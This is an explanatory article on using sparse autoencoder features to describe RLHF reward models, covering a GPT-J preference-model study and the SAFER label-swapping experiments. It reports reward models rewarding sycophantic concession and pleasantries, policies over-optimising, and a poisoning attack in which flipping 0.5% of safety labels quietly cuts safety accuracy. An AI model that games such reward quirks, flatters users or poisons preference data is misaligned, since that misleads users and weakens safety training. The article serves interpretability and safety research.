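# Describing reward models and trained policies with sparse autoencoder features

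## Reward models, policies and sparse autoencoders

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number that estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers use reward models in a stage of language model training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained, called the policy, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now combine RLHF with training on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but they still rely heavily on reward models for tone, helpfulness and safety.

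A reward model gives a score without a reason. If it gives one answer 3.1 points and another 0.3, it may be responding to accuracy, politeness or just length, and a policy trained on its scores will tend to learn to produce more of the same thing. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer one way to find out which it is. An SAE rebuilds the numbers inside a network from a small set of features, many of which a person can describe in a few words, such as "apology" or "contains a web address". Researchers have used these features to describe what a reward model rewards and what a trained policy optimizes for. Checking whether such a description is true requires additional tools.

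### How the score comes about

A reward model starts out as an ordinary language model, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at every layer. The output layer normally turns the final layer's activation into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace the output layer with a linear layer that has a single output, called a scalar head. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard design, in which the scalar head computes a weighted sum of the entries in the activation at the answer's last token.

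The training data consist of preference pairs: a prompt $x$ with an answer $y_c$ that an annotator chose and an answer $y_r$ that the annotator rejected. To turn choices into scores, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge picks $i$ over $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ gives

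$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training then makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.06 if the chosen answer leads by 2.8 points and about 2.86 if it trails by 2.8, so training adjusts the network mostly in response to the pairs it gets wrong.

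The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The constant could even vary by prompt, because both answers in a pair share the prompt. The data therefore provide no basis for judging whether 3.1 is a good score in itself. This matters for interpreting features because a feature that responds only to the prompt can add a great deal to both scores without affecting which answer wins.

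Policy training uses the finished reward model as its target. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the copy's. Without that penalty, according to Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, language models under this kind of training often end up writing nonsense.

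The objective has an exact solution, a policy that gives each answer its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the old model wrote two answers equally often and the reward model scores them 2.8 points apart. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring answer about 16 times as often, and with $\beta = 0.5$, about 270 times as often. Real training runs don't reach this ideal, but a modest quirk in the scores could still become a consistent tendency in the policy.

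### Annotators, reward model and policy can all differ

What the annotators prefer, what the reward model rewards and what the policy ends up pursuing can all differ from one another, though they are easy to confuse.

Annotators often disagree, so their judgments don't give a reward model a single target. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77%, some between pairs of annotators and some between annotators and researchers. Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is than another. In an example from the same paper, an evaluator always rates type A actions 1. The evaluator rates type B actions 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their value in the other 60% and rates them 0. A therefore wins most comparisons, although B has the higher average rating, 4 versus 1.

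The reward model then has to generalise from those choices, but many different reward functions fit them equally well, even with unlimited data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how reward models' choices differ from people's. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five traits at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness). A second rewrite produced the plain version, so that both answers in each pair had any artefacts of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait. Across the traits, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The strength of a trait correlated at −0.12 with the human choice and at +0.36 with the choice of a strong reward model.

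The reward models disagreed with the judges only about 15% of the time on lists, but more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when just one answer in a pair used jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. Training may therefore have turned a slight preference in the labels into a strong one in the models. However, different people judged the rewritten pairs and labeled the training data, so some of the disagreement may be between those two groups of people.

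Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is a preference whose source can be hard to identify. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. All five favoured agreement with the user more than 24% of the time, and the worst did so 63% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that annotators may favour a supportive answer over a true one even when they don't share the user's belief. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models favoured sycophantic answers about as often as the human judges did. A feature labelled "agrees with the user" could therefore describe a reward model accurately without showing whether the model learned the preference from human judgments or developed it some other way.

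Training a policy can also open a gap between score and quality. When a policy is optimised hard enough against an imperfect score, quality first improves and then declines, which Lambert calls over-optimisation. One experiment he reproduces split a preference dataset in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. A policy trained against one reward model kept scoring higher on it, but after about 150,000 training samples its score on the other stopped improving.

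Even a correct reward does not determine what the policy learns. If accurate answers in training nearly always came with a citation, a policy rewarded for accuracy could learn to produce citations instead, and nobody would notice until accurate answers and citations stopped occurring together. Casper and colleagues count this among the problems that better reward models can't fix. Features found in a reward model are therefore evidence about that reward model, and claims about the policy's objective need evidence from the policy.

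### What a sparse autoencoder does

Reading a network's activations entry by entry mostly fails to show what the network responds to, because a single entry tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual explanation, superposition. A network can store more concepts than it has dimensions if it assigns each concept a direction nearly at right angles to the rest and few concepts are present at once.

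An SAE tries to recover those directions. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, an encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

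ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat{x}$ is a fixed offset plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The squared error keeps the copy accurate, and the penalty on the total strength (the L1 norm) drives most strengths to zero. The SAE that *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) fitted to a reward model has 16,384 features and lets 64 of them be active at a time.

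The penalty makes the SAE systematically understate the strength of features, an effect called shrinkage. For a single feature whose direction has length one and whose true strength is $a$, the loss $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$ is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. Two popular variants of the SAE avoid shrinkage.

- TopK drops the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest values, sets the others to zero, and trains on squared error alone. The cost is that every token gets the same budget of features, however simple or crowded the text.
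- A gated SAE keeps the penalty but confines it to one part of the encoder. That part switches features on and off, while a separate part sets the strength of the ones that are on and so escapes the downward pull.

Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed activations better than the ReLU baseline at the same sparsity, and about as well as the gated design. TopK remains a common choice. For example, *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses it to avoid shrinkage.

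A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well from few features without explaining them well. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by holding a separate entry for each, but it would explain nothing. Large dictionaries also tend to have many dead features, which never fire. Up to 90% of features died in some of their training runs before they added countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE after they added them.

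### Where the labels come from

Nobody chooses in advance what the features represent, so researchers have to interpret each one after training. The standard procedure is to run the network on many texts, collect the passages where a feature is active, and ask a reader what those passages have in common. Because there are thousands of features, the reader is usually another language model, and its short description becomes the feature's label.

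Labels can also be graded automatically, using a method that Marks and colleagues describe. GPT-4 receives a series of tokens with the feature's strength on each, scaled from 0 to 10, and proposes an explanation. It then predicts the strengths as if the explanation were true. The label's grade is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

This grading rewards labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" got a high grade because it covers every case where the feature fires, even though it also covers many where it doesn't. They expect the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

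Labels written from activating texts are also limited for reward models, because they describe when a feature fires but not how it affects the score. A feature labeled "medical advice" might raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

### Ablation, with a worked example

Ablation tests the effect directly: set one feature's strength to zero, let the rest of the network run as before, and see how the output changes. The simplest case has the SAE immediately before the scalar head. The head is linear, so each feature has a fixed weight, namely the change in score per unit of its strength, and the score is a weighted sum of feature strengths plus a constant. (It is also possible to build a reward model that computes its score this way by design, as Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, do.)

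Take three features and two answers to the same prompt, and leave out the constant, which cancels in any comparison.

| | Apology (weight +0.8) | On topic (weight +0.5) | URL (weight −1.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | strength 2, adds 1.6 | strength 3, adds 1.5 | strength 0 | 3.1 |
| Answer B | strength 0 | strength 3, adds 1.5 | strength 1, subtracts 1.2 | 0.3 |

The gap is 2.8 points, so the model puts the probability that A is preferred at $\sigma(2.8) \approx 0.94$. Ablating the apology feature lowers A's score by 1.6 points, which reduces the gap to 1.2 and the probability to $\sigma(1.2) \approx 0.77$. A still scores higher without the apology feature because of B's web address.

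The "on topic" feature supplies nearly half of A's score and all of B's positive points, but ablating it in both answers doesn't change the preference at all. It therefore doesn't help explain the choice between these two answers, even though ranking features by their contribution to the score would put it near the top.

This assumes that the SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly, which it never does. The reconstruction error, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$, also affects the score, because the real reward model's head takes the full activation as input. If the error lowers A's score by 0.8 and raises B's by 0.6, the real scores are 2.3 and 0.9, and the model prefers A with probability 0.80, compared with 0.94 from the features alone. Ablating the apology feature with the error left in place lowers A's score to 0.7 and leaves B's at 0.9, so the model now prefers B with probability 0.55. With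 the features alone, the same ablation would only weaken the preference for A, not reverse it.

A small error does not rule this out. The effect on the reward depends on how much of the error lies along the direction that the head reads, and the squared-error loss treats all directions alike. How large the error appears also depends on the measure. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of their largest SAE, which has 16 million features, the result scored 98.2% on a common measure where setting the activations to zero scores 0%. By a stricter measure, GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. That figure won't transfer to a reward model with a different head and a different SAE, but it does show that the error can't be assumed to be negligible.

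Ablation requires a fresh run of the network for each feature, which gets expensive over thousands of features and thousands of texts. Attribution patching is a cheap substitute. It multiplies the change in strength by the slope of the score at the current point:

$$\Delta r \approx -\,z_i\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial z_i}.$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every feature. With a linear head the estimate is exact. For the apology feature it is −2 × 0.8 = −1.6, the same as ablation. When the SAE sits in the middle of the network, with many non-linear layers above it, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the first unit of apology added 1.6 points and any further apology added nothing. At strength 2 the slope is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect, while ablation still lowers A's score by the full 1.6 points. The estimate is useful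 for choosing a shortlist of features, which then need to be tested by ablation.

### Four questions for any feature description

Saying that a reward model "rewards apologies" based on its features involves several claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the rest. The following questions separate these claims.

1. Is the label right? Shi and colleagues had people and GPT-4o rate 500 random features for relevance to safety on a five-point scale. The two gave the same rating to over 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points. So GPT-4o can stand in for a human reader on that task. But both read the same activating passages, so neither was in a position to catch the "stop" mistake. Catching it takes new texts that fit the label, and a look at whether the feature fires on them.

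2. Does the feature change the output? A feature can be stronger in chosen answers than in rejected ones without the reward model making any use of it. Ablation or steering (raising or lowering the strength on purpose) can settle this, and for a reward model the quantity to measure is the gap between two answers. A null result is weaker than it looks, because a second feature may carry the same information and keep the score where it was.

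3. Do the named features account for most of the effect? Ten features can each pass an ablation test and together explain a small part of a preference, with the rest spread over hundreds of unnamed features and the reconstruction error. The natural test is to remove all the named features at once and see how much of the preference survives.

4. Would a simpler method have found it? Bharadwaj and colleagues showed that reward models lean towards vagueness and jargon using nothing but rewritten answers and the scores they received. An SAE that turns up a taste for jargon has told developers something they could have learned without opening the model. On the other hand, those researchers had to choose their five traits in advance. The case for SAEs rests largely on the hope that they will turn up things nobody thought to put on the list.

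## Which features move one preference model's score

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024), posted on the forum LessWrong, was an early attempt to describe a reward model, which it calls a "preference model", through its SAE features. Riggs and Brinkmann looked for features that raise or lower one model's score, then wrote their own answers to see if they could raise or lower the score on purpose. The work was exploratory and the model was weak even for its time, but they tried both ablation and their own answers, and reported where each fell short. Commenters raised objections that also apply to most later work of this kind.

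### From 32,000 features to a shortlist

The model has about seven billion parameters and is identified as GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, with a scalar head trained on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset. The dataset holds about 160,000 preference pairs, each with two assistant replies. Brinkmann trained gated SAEs on six layers (2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20), using 125 million tokens of web text and helpful-harmless conversations. Each SAE has about 32,000 features, for activations with about 4,000 entries. All six are available in Elriggs's repository *rm* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

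The paper drops the longest conversations, runs the model on the remaining pairs, and keeps the 2,000 with the largest gap in score between the chosen and rejected answers, a little over 1% of the data. Large gaps make it easier to see what a feature contributes, but this selection could miss features that matter mostly when the two scores are close, and the paper says it will have missed many features for this reason.

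They then ranked the features by attribution patching. Because a single slope can mislead when an SAE sits in the middle of the network, they used integrated gradients with four steps, which averages the slope over several points between a feature's absence and its actual strength $z_i$:

$$\Delta r \approx -\,z_i \cdot \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{\partial r}{\partial z_i}\bigg|_{\text{point } k}.$$

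Averaging the slopes corrects the estimate for the apology feature, whose first unit of strength adds 1.6 points and whose second adds nothing. The slopes at strengths 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 are 1.6, 1.6, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.8, and multiplying it by the feature's strength of 2 gives the full 1.6 points.

The estimate narrowed 32,000 features to the 300 that appeared to affect the score most. Those 300 were then ablated one at a time to measure the actual change in score, which took about a hundredth of the compute needed to ablate all 32,000 this way.

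The top features in such a list still need sorting by hand, because some are active on nearly any text. These move the scores of both answers and don't explain the choice between them. The paper suggests starting from a hypothesis, writing examples that fit it and counterexamples that don't, and looking for features that affect only the examples. Without a hypothesis, it suggests looking at the top features for a single answer, discarding the ones that are always on, and using the rest to form a hypothesis.

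The post covers only the features the researchers found interesting enough to test with new answers. According to the post, many others looked like reasonable things to reward, such as staying on topic and using correct grammar. The published list therefore shows the model's odder preferences and leaves out much of what it rewards.

### What the model penalised

The clearest case is a feature in layer 12 that activates on the word "know" after "I don't". In one pair from the dataset, the answer that people chose contained the phrase and scored 4.79. Ablating the feature raised that score to 6.02. The rejected answer's score didn't change, because the feature wasn't active there. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the extra 1.23 points multiply the odds in favour of the chosen answer by about 3.4.

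A change of 1.23 points is large for one feature, since the average gap between chosen and rejected answers in the whole dataset was 1.04 points, according to Riggs in the comments. However, the 1.23 figure comes from the examples where removing the feature changed the score most, so it is near the top of the feature's range and we can't infer much from it about a typical answer.

The researchers also wrote a prompt to which "I don't know" was the intended answer. That answer scored −7.19, lower than both "Paris is the capital of France" and a "yo mama" joke. Only the order of the scores matters, not their sign.

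A second penalty applied to repeated text. The test averaged results over five questions, such as who wrote *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and four paraphrases of the answers. Ablating the repetition features had its largest effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and none on the unrelated answers that served as a baseline. This is good evidence for the label "repeated text", which predicts this pattern. A feature that responded to some topic in the original examples would not have produced it.

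The third penalty was for URLs, and it involved a group of features. One fired on the "://" after "https", another on the slash after ".com", and others on other parts of the URL. Test answers containing made-up web addresses scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris.

### What it rewarded

The preference model scored answers higher when they included pleasantries. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement about the capital of France raised its score well above that of the statement alone. One feature fired on "No problem" only when "Thank you" came before it, a condition that an automatic label written from a few passages could easily have missed. Four features were involved: one for the thanks, two for different parts of the reply and one for the punctuation after "thank you".

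Adding a statement that the user was right and the assistant wrong also raised the score considerably. Three features accounted for part of the increase, one for "I stand corrected" and two for "You're right". The researchers got the same result on three more questions, about the author of *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. They considered this among their best results. It is also the most worrying, because a policy trained on such scores could learn to back down from correct answers.

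Other features failed the test. Some that fired on famous names and film titles seemed to matter in the original pairs, but the researchers could not move the score by writing answers that used them. Riggs suspected that these features belonged to a group that responds to items in a list, much as the URL features worked together, but he had not tried answers built around lists. If he is right, the features did affect the score but were mislabeled, and the mistake showed up when the handmade answers failed to move the score.

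### Why ablation rarely closed the gap

The handmade answers allow a stricter test. If adding "Thank you. No problem!" raises an answer's score because of four features, ablating all four should return the score to that of the plain answer. The test covered several placements of the thanks around "France's capital is Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The score returned fully in only two versions, both using "The capital of France is Paris". In the most heavily padded version of "France's capital is Paris", the score dropped a lot but stayed above that of the plain answer.

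In nearly every case, ablating features did not remove the whole difference in reward. Part of the bonus for conceding remained, and removing the five most important URL features did not make the made-up addresses score the same as the fact about Paris. One of the authors' main conclusions is that they could not explain all of the differences in reward with SAE features, although they "tried for a couple hours".

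Part of the shortfall comes from the handmade answers. A person who adds a phrase to an answer usually adds other things too. In the "I don't know" test, only some answers ended in punctuation, and the model scored punctuated answers higher. Ablating the "I don't know" feature couldn't remove that difference. Riggs and Brinkmann also say they don't know what change to the text would correspond to ablating a single feature. If a feature fires on an exclamation mark, the matching edit could be to delete the mark or to replace it with a full stop, and the score may depend on which edit is used.

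Another part comes from the dictionary, because an SAE can split what a person would call one concept across several features. A second search, run with one repetition feature ablated, found another that fires on the punctuation after repeated text. With both ablated, three of the four acceptable answers in that test scored about the same. The directions of these two features had a cosine similarity of 0.14 (1 means identical, 0 means at right angles), while two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Only four other features had directions closer to that of the first. But 0.14 is still low enough that a researcher who removed only obvious near-duplicates would probably have missed the second feature. Even with this feature and the next few on the list ablated, some of the gap between repeated and fresh answers remained.

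In the later layers, the SAEs' features were also harder to interpret and their reconstructions were worse. The researchers were puzzled by layer 20, where the reconstructions pointed in nearly the same direction as the real activations but left a very large share of the variance unexplained. This could happen if the activations in that layer have a large part in common. Suppose every activation is a shared vector of length 10 plus an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. An SAE that always outputs the shared vector would have a cosine similarity of 0.995 but explain none of the variance.

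If something like this happened in layer 20, it would matter a great deal for a reward model, because the preference between two answers comes entirely from the individual parts, which such an SAE would lose. The paper speculates that late-layer activations, particularly in a reward model, may not be sums of a few features. It proposes training an SAE partly on preserving the difference in reward, since most of the trained features did not affect the score.

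The ablations therefore show that the named features influence the score, but not how much of each preference they account for, and the post gives no overall percentage. A description such as "this model marks down URLs" gets the direction of the effect right but explains only part of the mechanism.

### Would reading the answers have been enough?

A reader asked whether the SAEs had been necessary, since someone could notice that many high-scoring answers contain "thank you", add the phrase to other answers and watch the score rise. The reader thought AI companies already did this and had found strong spurious preferences that way, such as the one for longer answers.

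Riggs first replied that he had little confidence in his current setup for finding spurious preferences in a large dataset without a hypothesis. When the reader pressed him, he said features might still be useful because they can suggest hypotheses and show what else an edit has changed. For example, someone who shortens an answer to test the effect of length may also delete the final full stop without noticing. A list of the features that changed would reveal the deletion if the SAE has a feature for it.

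The second reason is better, because the post reports this same problem with punctuation. But it is about what features could do. The post doesn't compare what one person finds using features with what another finds using only the answers and scores.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, later tested plain reading by showing GPT-4o pairs of answers and having it name the behaviours that the reward model seemed to favour. They checked each explanation by rewriting the lower-scoring answer to add the behaviour, which should raise its score, and the higher-scoring answer to remove it, which should lower its score. Only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model, compared with 19% to 23% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes.

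Plausible explanations based on reading alone are often wrong, or at least fail when tested with a rewrite. (Rewrites have side effects, so a few correct explanations probably failed too.) This only slightly strengthens the case for looking inside the model. He and colleagues raised the pass rate to between 38% and 48% without SAE features, by training small language models on the outcomes of such tests. The SAE features for names and films also failed a version of this test, which used the handmade answers in the 2024 study.

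Methods that don't use SAEs can also find biases that nobody would think to list in advance. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to propose and refine candidate biases. They found that a leading open reward model favoured answers with redundant spacing and answers with hallucinated content. The preference for redundant spacing is as odd as anything in the 2024 post, so odd findings alone can't justify training SAEs.

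### Answers that no assistant would write

Another commenter, who posts as nostalgebraist, counted the training pairs in which only one answer contained a given string. The answer containing "https://" was rejected in 940 pairs and chosen in 199, a rejection rate of 83%. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165, or 58%. The penalties came from these imbalances, but always rejecting the answer with the string would give the wrong verdict on many real pairs.

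As nostalgebraist pointed out, the model may simply misjudge the 199 pairs where the answer with the URL should win. If it gets them right, the URL feature might be active but outweighed by other features. Or the feature might be inactive on those answers, in which case it responds to something narrower than URLs and its label is too broad. The model might also rely on something the SAE never learned to represent. Running the model and the SAE on those pairs would distinguish these cases and would have taken little compute. Riggs discussed the weaknesses of the model and the data in a reply but did not include this experiment.

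The handmade answers are unlike anything in the training data, so they can't show how the model judges realistic answers. It may judge those more sensibly and go wrong only on strange ones. Riggs accepted this as the most likely explanation for the thank-you bonus. As far as he knew, though he hadn't checked, no assistant in the dataset ever thanked itself and then replied to its own thanks. The test answers were also short, with under 100 tokens in each prompt, and did not cover multi-turn conversations.

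This objection applies less to the penalties. The 1.23-point effect of "I don't know" came from a real answer in the dataset, and more than a thousand real pairs have a URL in only one of the two responses.

A reward model's errors on strange text can matter because optimisation favours whatever scores well, including text that no annotator ever saw. One commenter took the results as a reason to keep a trained policy close to the original model, as the KL penalty in RLHF does. A bonus for self-addressed thanks would do little harm while the policy writes ordinary answers, but it could do a lot once training has moved the policy further from the original model. Problems can also arise without strange wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports contradictory preferences after small changes that preserve the meaning.

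### A crude model or a crude method?

The commenter gwern found the features "very superficial". Penalising web addresses simply for being web addresses is a bad rule, since a language model has memorised many useful ones. Either SAEs can only express simple preferences and miss the more complex computations that correct for them, or the reward model really had learned something this crude.

Riggs guessed that these problems arose because the model was "just very dumb", and said he would be very surprised to find them in the reward model behind ChatGPT. He also thought that an SAE may split one concept into more features than necessary, as it seemed to have done with URLs. In reply to nostalgebraist, he added that the helpful-harmless data are inconsistent and that the model is bad at separating chosen from rejected answers.

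One of his figures suggests that the model was worse than he said. It had trained on about 136,000 of 156,000 pairs. The average gap in favour of the chosen answer was 1.36 points on those pairs and 1.04 on all of them. For both averages to be right, the gap on the other 20,000 pairs must have averaged about −1.1, so the model scored the rejected answer higher on average. If these figures are correct, what the model learned about the annotators' preferences did not carry over to pairs outside its training set. Its features can still describe its scores correctly, but they are a poor guide to what people wanted.

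Newer reward models are far better at choosing correct answers, but some of the same biases remain. *One Bias After Another* added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers to factual and mathematical questions and scored them with five reward models, one of which led a standard leaderboard. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with the hedge. When the correct answer carried the hedge, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Hedging is milder than saying "I don't know", but it also lowers the score. This penalty was measured without an SAE, so at least this kind of crude preference comes from the reward models themselves, and Riggs was too optimistic if he expected it to disappear with better ones.

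In the same experiments, the researchers averaged the activations of hedged answers and of direct ones, subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, and removed it from the final layer. This greatly reduced the penalty on hedging, and a similar procedure worked for length but not for sycophancy. Removing the three most obvious features behind the GPT-J model's bonus for telling users they are right also did not eliminate that bonus. A couple more hours of searching might have found the rest of the features, but this kind of preference may not reduce to a short list of directions.

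## Safety features tested by changing the training labels

Riggs and Brinkmann tested features by ablating them in a finished reward model, while Shi and colleagues tested them by changing the training data. They used a reward model's features to select preference pairs, swapped the labels on those pairs so that the rejected answer counted as the chosen one, and trained a new reward model on the altered data. If the features track what a reward model learns about safety from the labels, the new model should be worse than the original at judging safety and about as good at everything else.

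That is roughly what happened, and the effect was large. But the result is better evidence about the training labels than about how the original reward model computes its scores. The description of the top-ranked feature also seems nearly the opposite of what the feature responds to.

### Choosing 32 features out of 16,384

The SAFER method dates from July 2025, and a January 2026 revision added a small steering test. The reward models are Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, open language models from Meta, each fitted with a scalar head. Both were trained on about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. On RewardBench, a public set of pairs with known right answers, the 1B model chose correctly in 92.30% of the safety pairs and 89.39% of the ordinary chat pairs. The 3B model scored 94.86% on safety and 89.11% on chat.

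The SAE takes activations as input from three quarters of the way through the network, so several non-linear layers separate its features from the score. It was trained first on 100 million tokens of general web text, with one activation per token, and then on the preference data, with only the activation at the last token of each sentence. That last activation can carry information about the whole sentence, so the second stage probably favours features for things like refusing a request over features for single words.

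To find the features that matter for safety, Shi and colleagues gave each feature $i$ a contrast score:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}}{h_i^{+} + h_i^{-} + C}.$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the feature's average strengths in chosen and rejected answers, and $C$ is a small positive constant. The score lies between −1 and +1. A feature that is equally strong in chosen and rejected answers gets a score of zero, which filters out the always-on features that the GPT-J study had to discard by hand. The constant lowers the scores of features that rarely fire. With $C = 0.1$, a feature with average strengths of 0.02 and 0 scores 0.17 instead of 1. A feature with strengths of 3 and 1 is barely affected, scoring 0.49 instead of 0.50.

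GPT-4o then rated features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety. The 100 features with the largest contrast scores, positive or negative, were mostly rated near 5, while ratings for 100 random features were spread across the scale. This is reassuring but not very surprising, since people who label a safety dataset mostly choose between answers based on safety. Shi and colleagues kept 32 safety features for the experiments. Some activate on refusals to give illegal guidance or the protection of private data, others on insults or cybercrime.

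Each preference pair gets a safety score based on how much the strength of these 32 features differs between the chosen and the rejected answer. In one pair, the user asked for a named man's credit card details. The chosen answer refused, the rejected answer offered to supply them, and the pair scored 5.88. In another pair, which scored 8.09, the chosen answer declined to curse the user's friend and the rejected one was a string of insults.

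### Swapping the labels

The researchers swapped the labels on the pairs with the highest safety scores and trained new reward models from the original Llama models. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen pairs and with the pairs whose two answers the reward model scored furthest apart. The table gives the 1B model's accuracy on RewardBench, with safety first and chat second. Without any swaps, its accuracy is 92.30 on safety and 89.39 on chat.

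| Labels swapped | Picked by safety features | Picked by reward gap | Picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 83.11 / 89.11 | 89.86 / 88.83 | 93.24 / 91.90 |
| 1% | 79.73 / 89.11 | 86.08 / 79.61 | 91.89 / 89.94 |
| 2.5% | 78.11 / 87.71 | 82.03 / 63.69 | 92.03 / 88.27 |
| 5% | 71.76 / 91.34 | 77.70 / 57.54 | 92.84 / 84.08 |

Swapping the labels on 5% of the pairs, or about 5,100, lowered the model's safety accuracy by more than 20 points when the pairs were chosen using the features. Chat accuracy varied by a couple of points with no trend, so the chat score of 91.34 is probably noise rather than an improvement. The 3B model's results were similar, with safety accuracy falling to 75.14 and chat accuracy at 90.50.

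The most informative comparison is with swapping the labels of pairs that have a large reward gap. These swaps should do the most damage, because the Bradley-Terry loss grows with the size of the mistake. They lowered chat accuracy to 57.54, where guessing would get 50, but hurt safety less than swapping the pairs chosen by their features. So choosing pairs by their features doesn't just find those with the largest reward gaps.

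Chat performance was probably preserved because many of the swapped pairs contrast an answer that refuses a dangerous request with one that complies. A new model can learn from this pattern to prefer compliance in such cases without changing its other preferences. Random swaps have no such pattern.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that someone could also use this method as an attack. Swapping only 0.5% of the labels, about 510 pairs, lowered safety accuracy by 9 points and left chat accuracy unchanged, so a developer who checked only the quality of ordinary conversation would have missed the damage. The researchers did not train a policy with the damaged reward models, so it's unclear how much less safe the resulting policy would be.

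### Would a simpler way of picking pairs do as well?

Neither comparison targeted safety. Beating them shows that the features carry information about safety, but a much simpler rule might capture it too. In the pairs that the paper prints, chosen answers with high scores tend to open with "I cannot" or a similar phrase. A developer could swap the labels of pairs where only the chosen answer contains such a phrase and measure how far safety falls. PKU-SafeRLHF also marks each answer as safe or unsafe, so a developer could, without examining the model's internals, swap the labels of pairs where a safe answer was chosen over an unsafe one.

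Two other controls would test whether the SAE adds anything. One is to score the pairs with 32 features chosen at random. The other is to skip the SAE, subtract the average activation of rejected answers from that of chosen ones, and score the pairs along the resulting direction. If this direction did the same damage, the reward model's activations would contain the information about safety, but dividing them into features would have done little to help find it. The SAE features would still have the advantage of descriptions, if those are correct.

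Some of the printed pairs suggest that the features respond to more than refusal. In one, the user asks how to commit fraud on online marketplaces and both answers give tips, but the pair scores 5.33. In another, both answers explain how to manipulate an online vote, and the pair scores −4.45. The features may respond to one answer being more harmful than the other, or to something unrelated to safety, such as whether an answer starts with a numbered list, but two pairs are too few to tell.

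The experiment also treats the 32 features as a group. Ranking pairs by one feature at a time would be a harder test. If the data privacy feature is described accurately, swapping the labels on the pairs it ranks highest should make the new model worse on privacy without changing its judgments about insults. If the model got equally worse at both, "data privacy" would be too narrow a name for a feature that represents something like refusal in general. The experiment supports the claim that these features as a group concern safety, but provides little evidence for the description of any one feature.

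### Differing between answers and causing the score

A high contrast score doesn't show that the reward model uses a feature. Suppose that safe answers nearly always apologise and decline the request, and that the reward model gives 2 points for declining and nothing for apologising. The apology and declining features would get about the same contrast score and rank the same pairs highest, so swapping the labels on those pairs would do the same damage for either feature. Ablation would distinguish them, because only ablating the declining feature would lower the reward.

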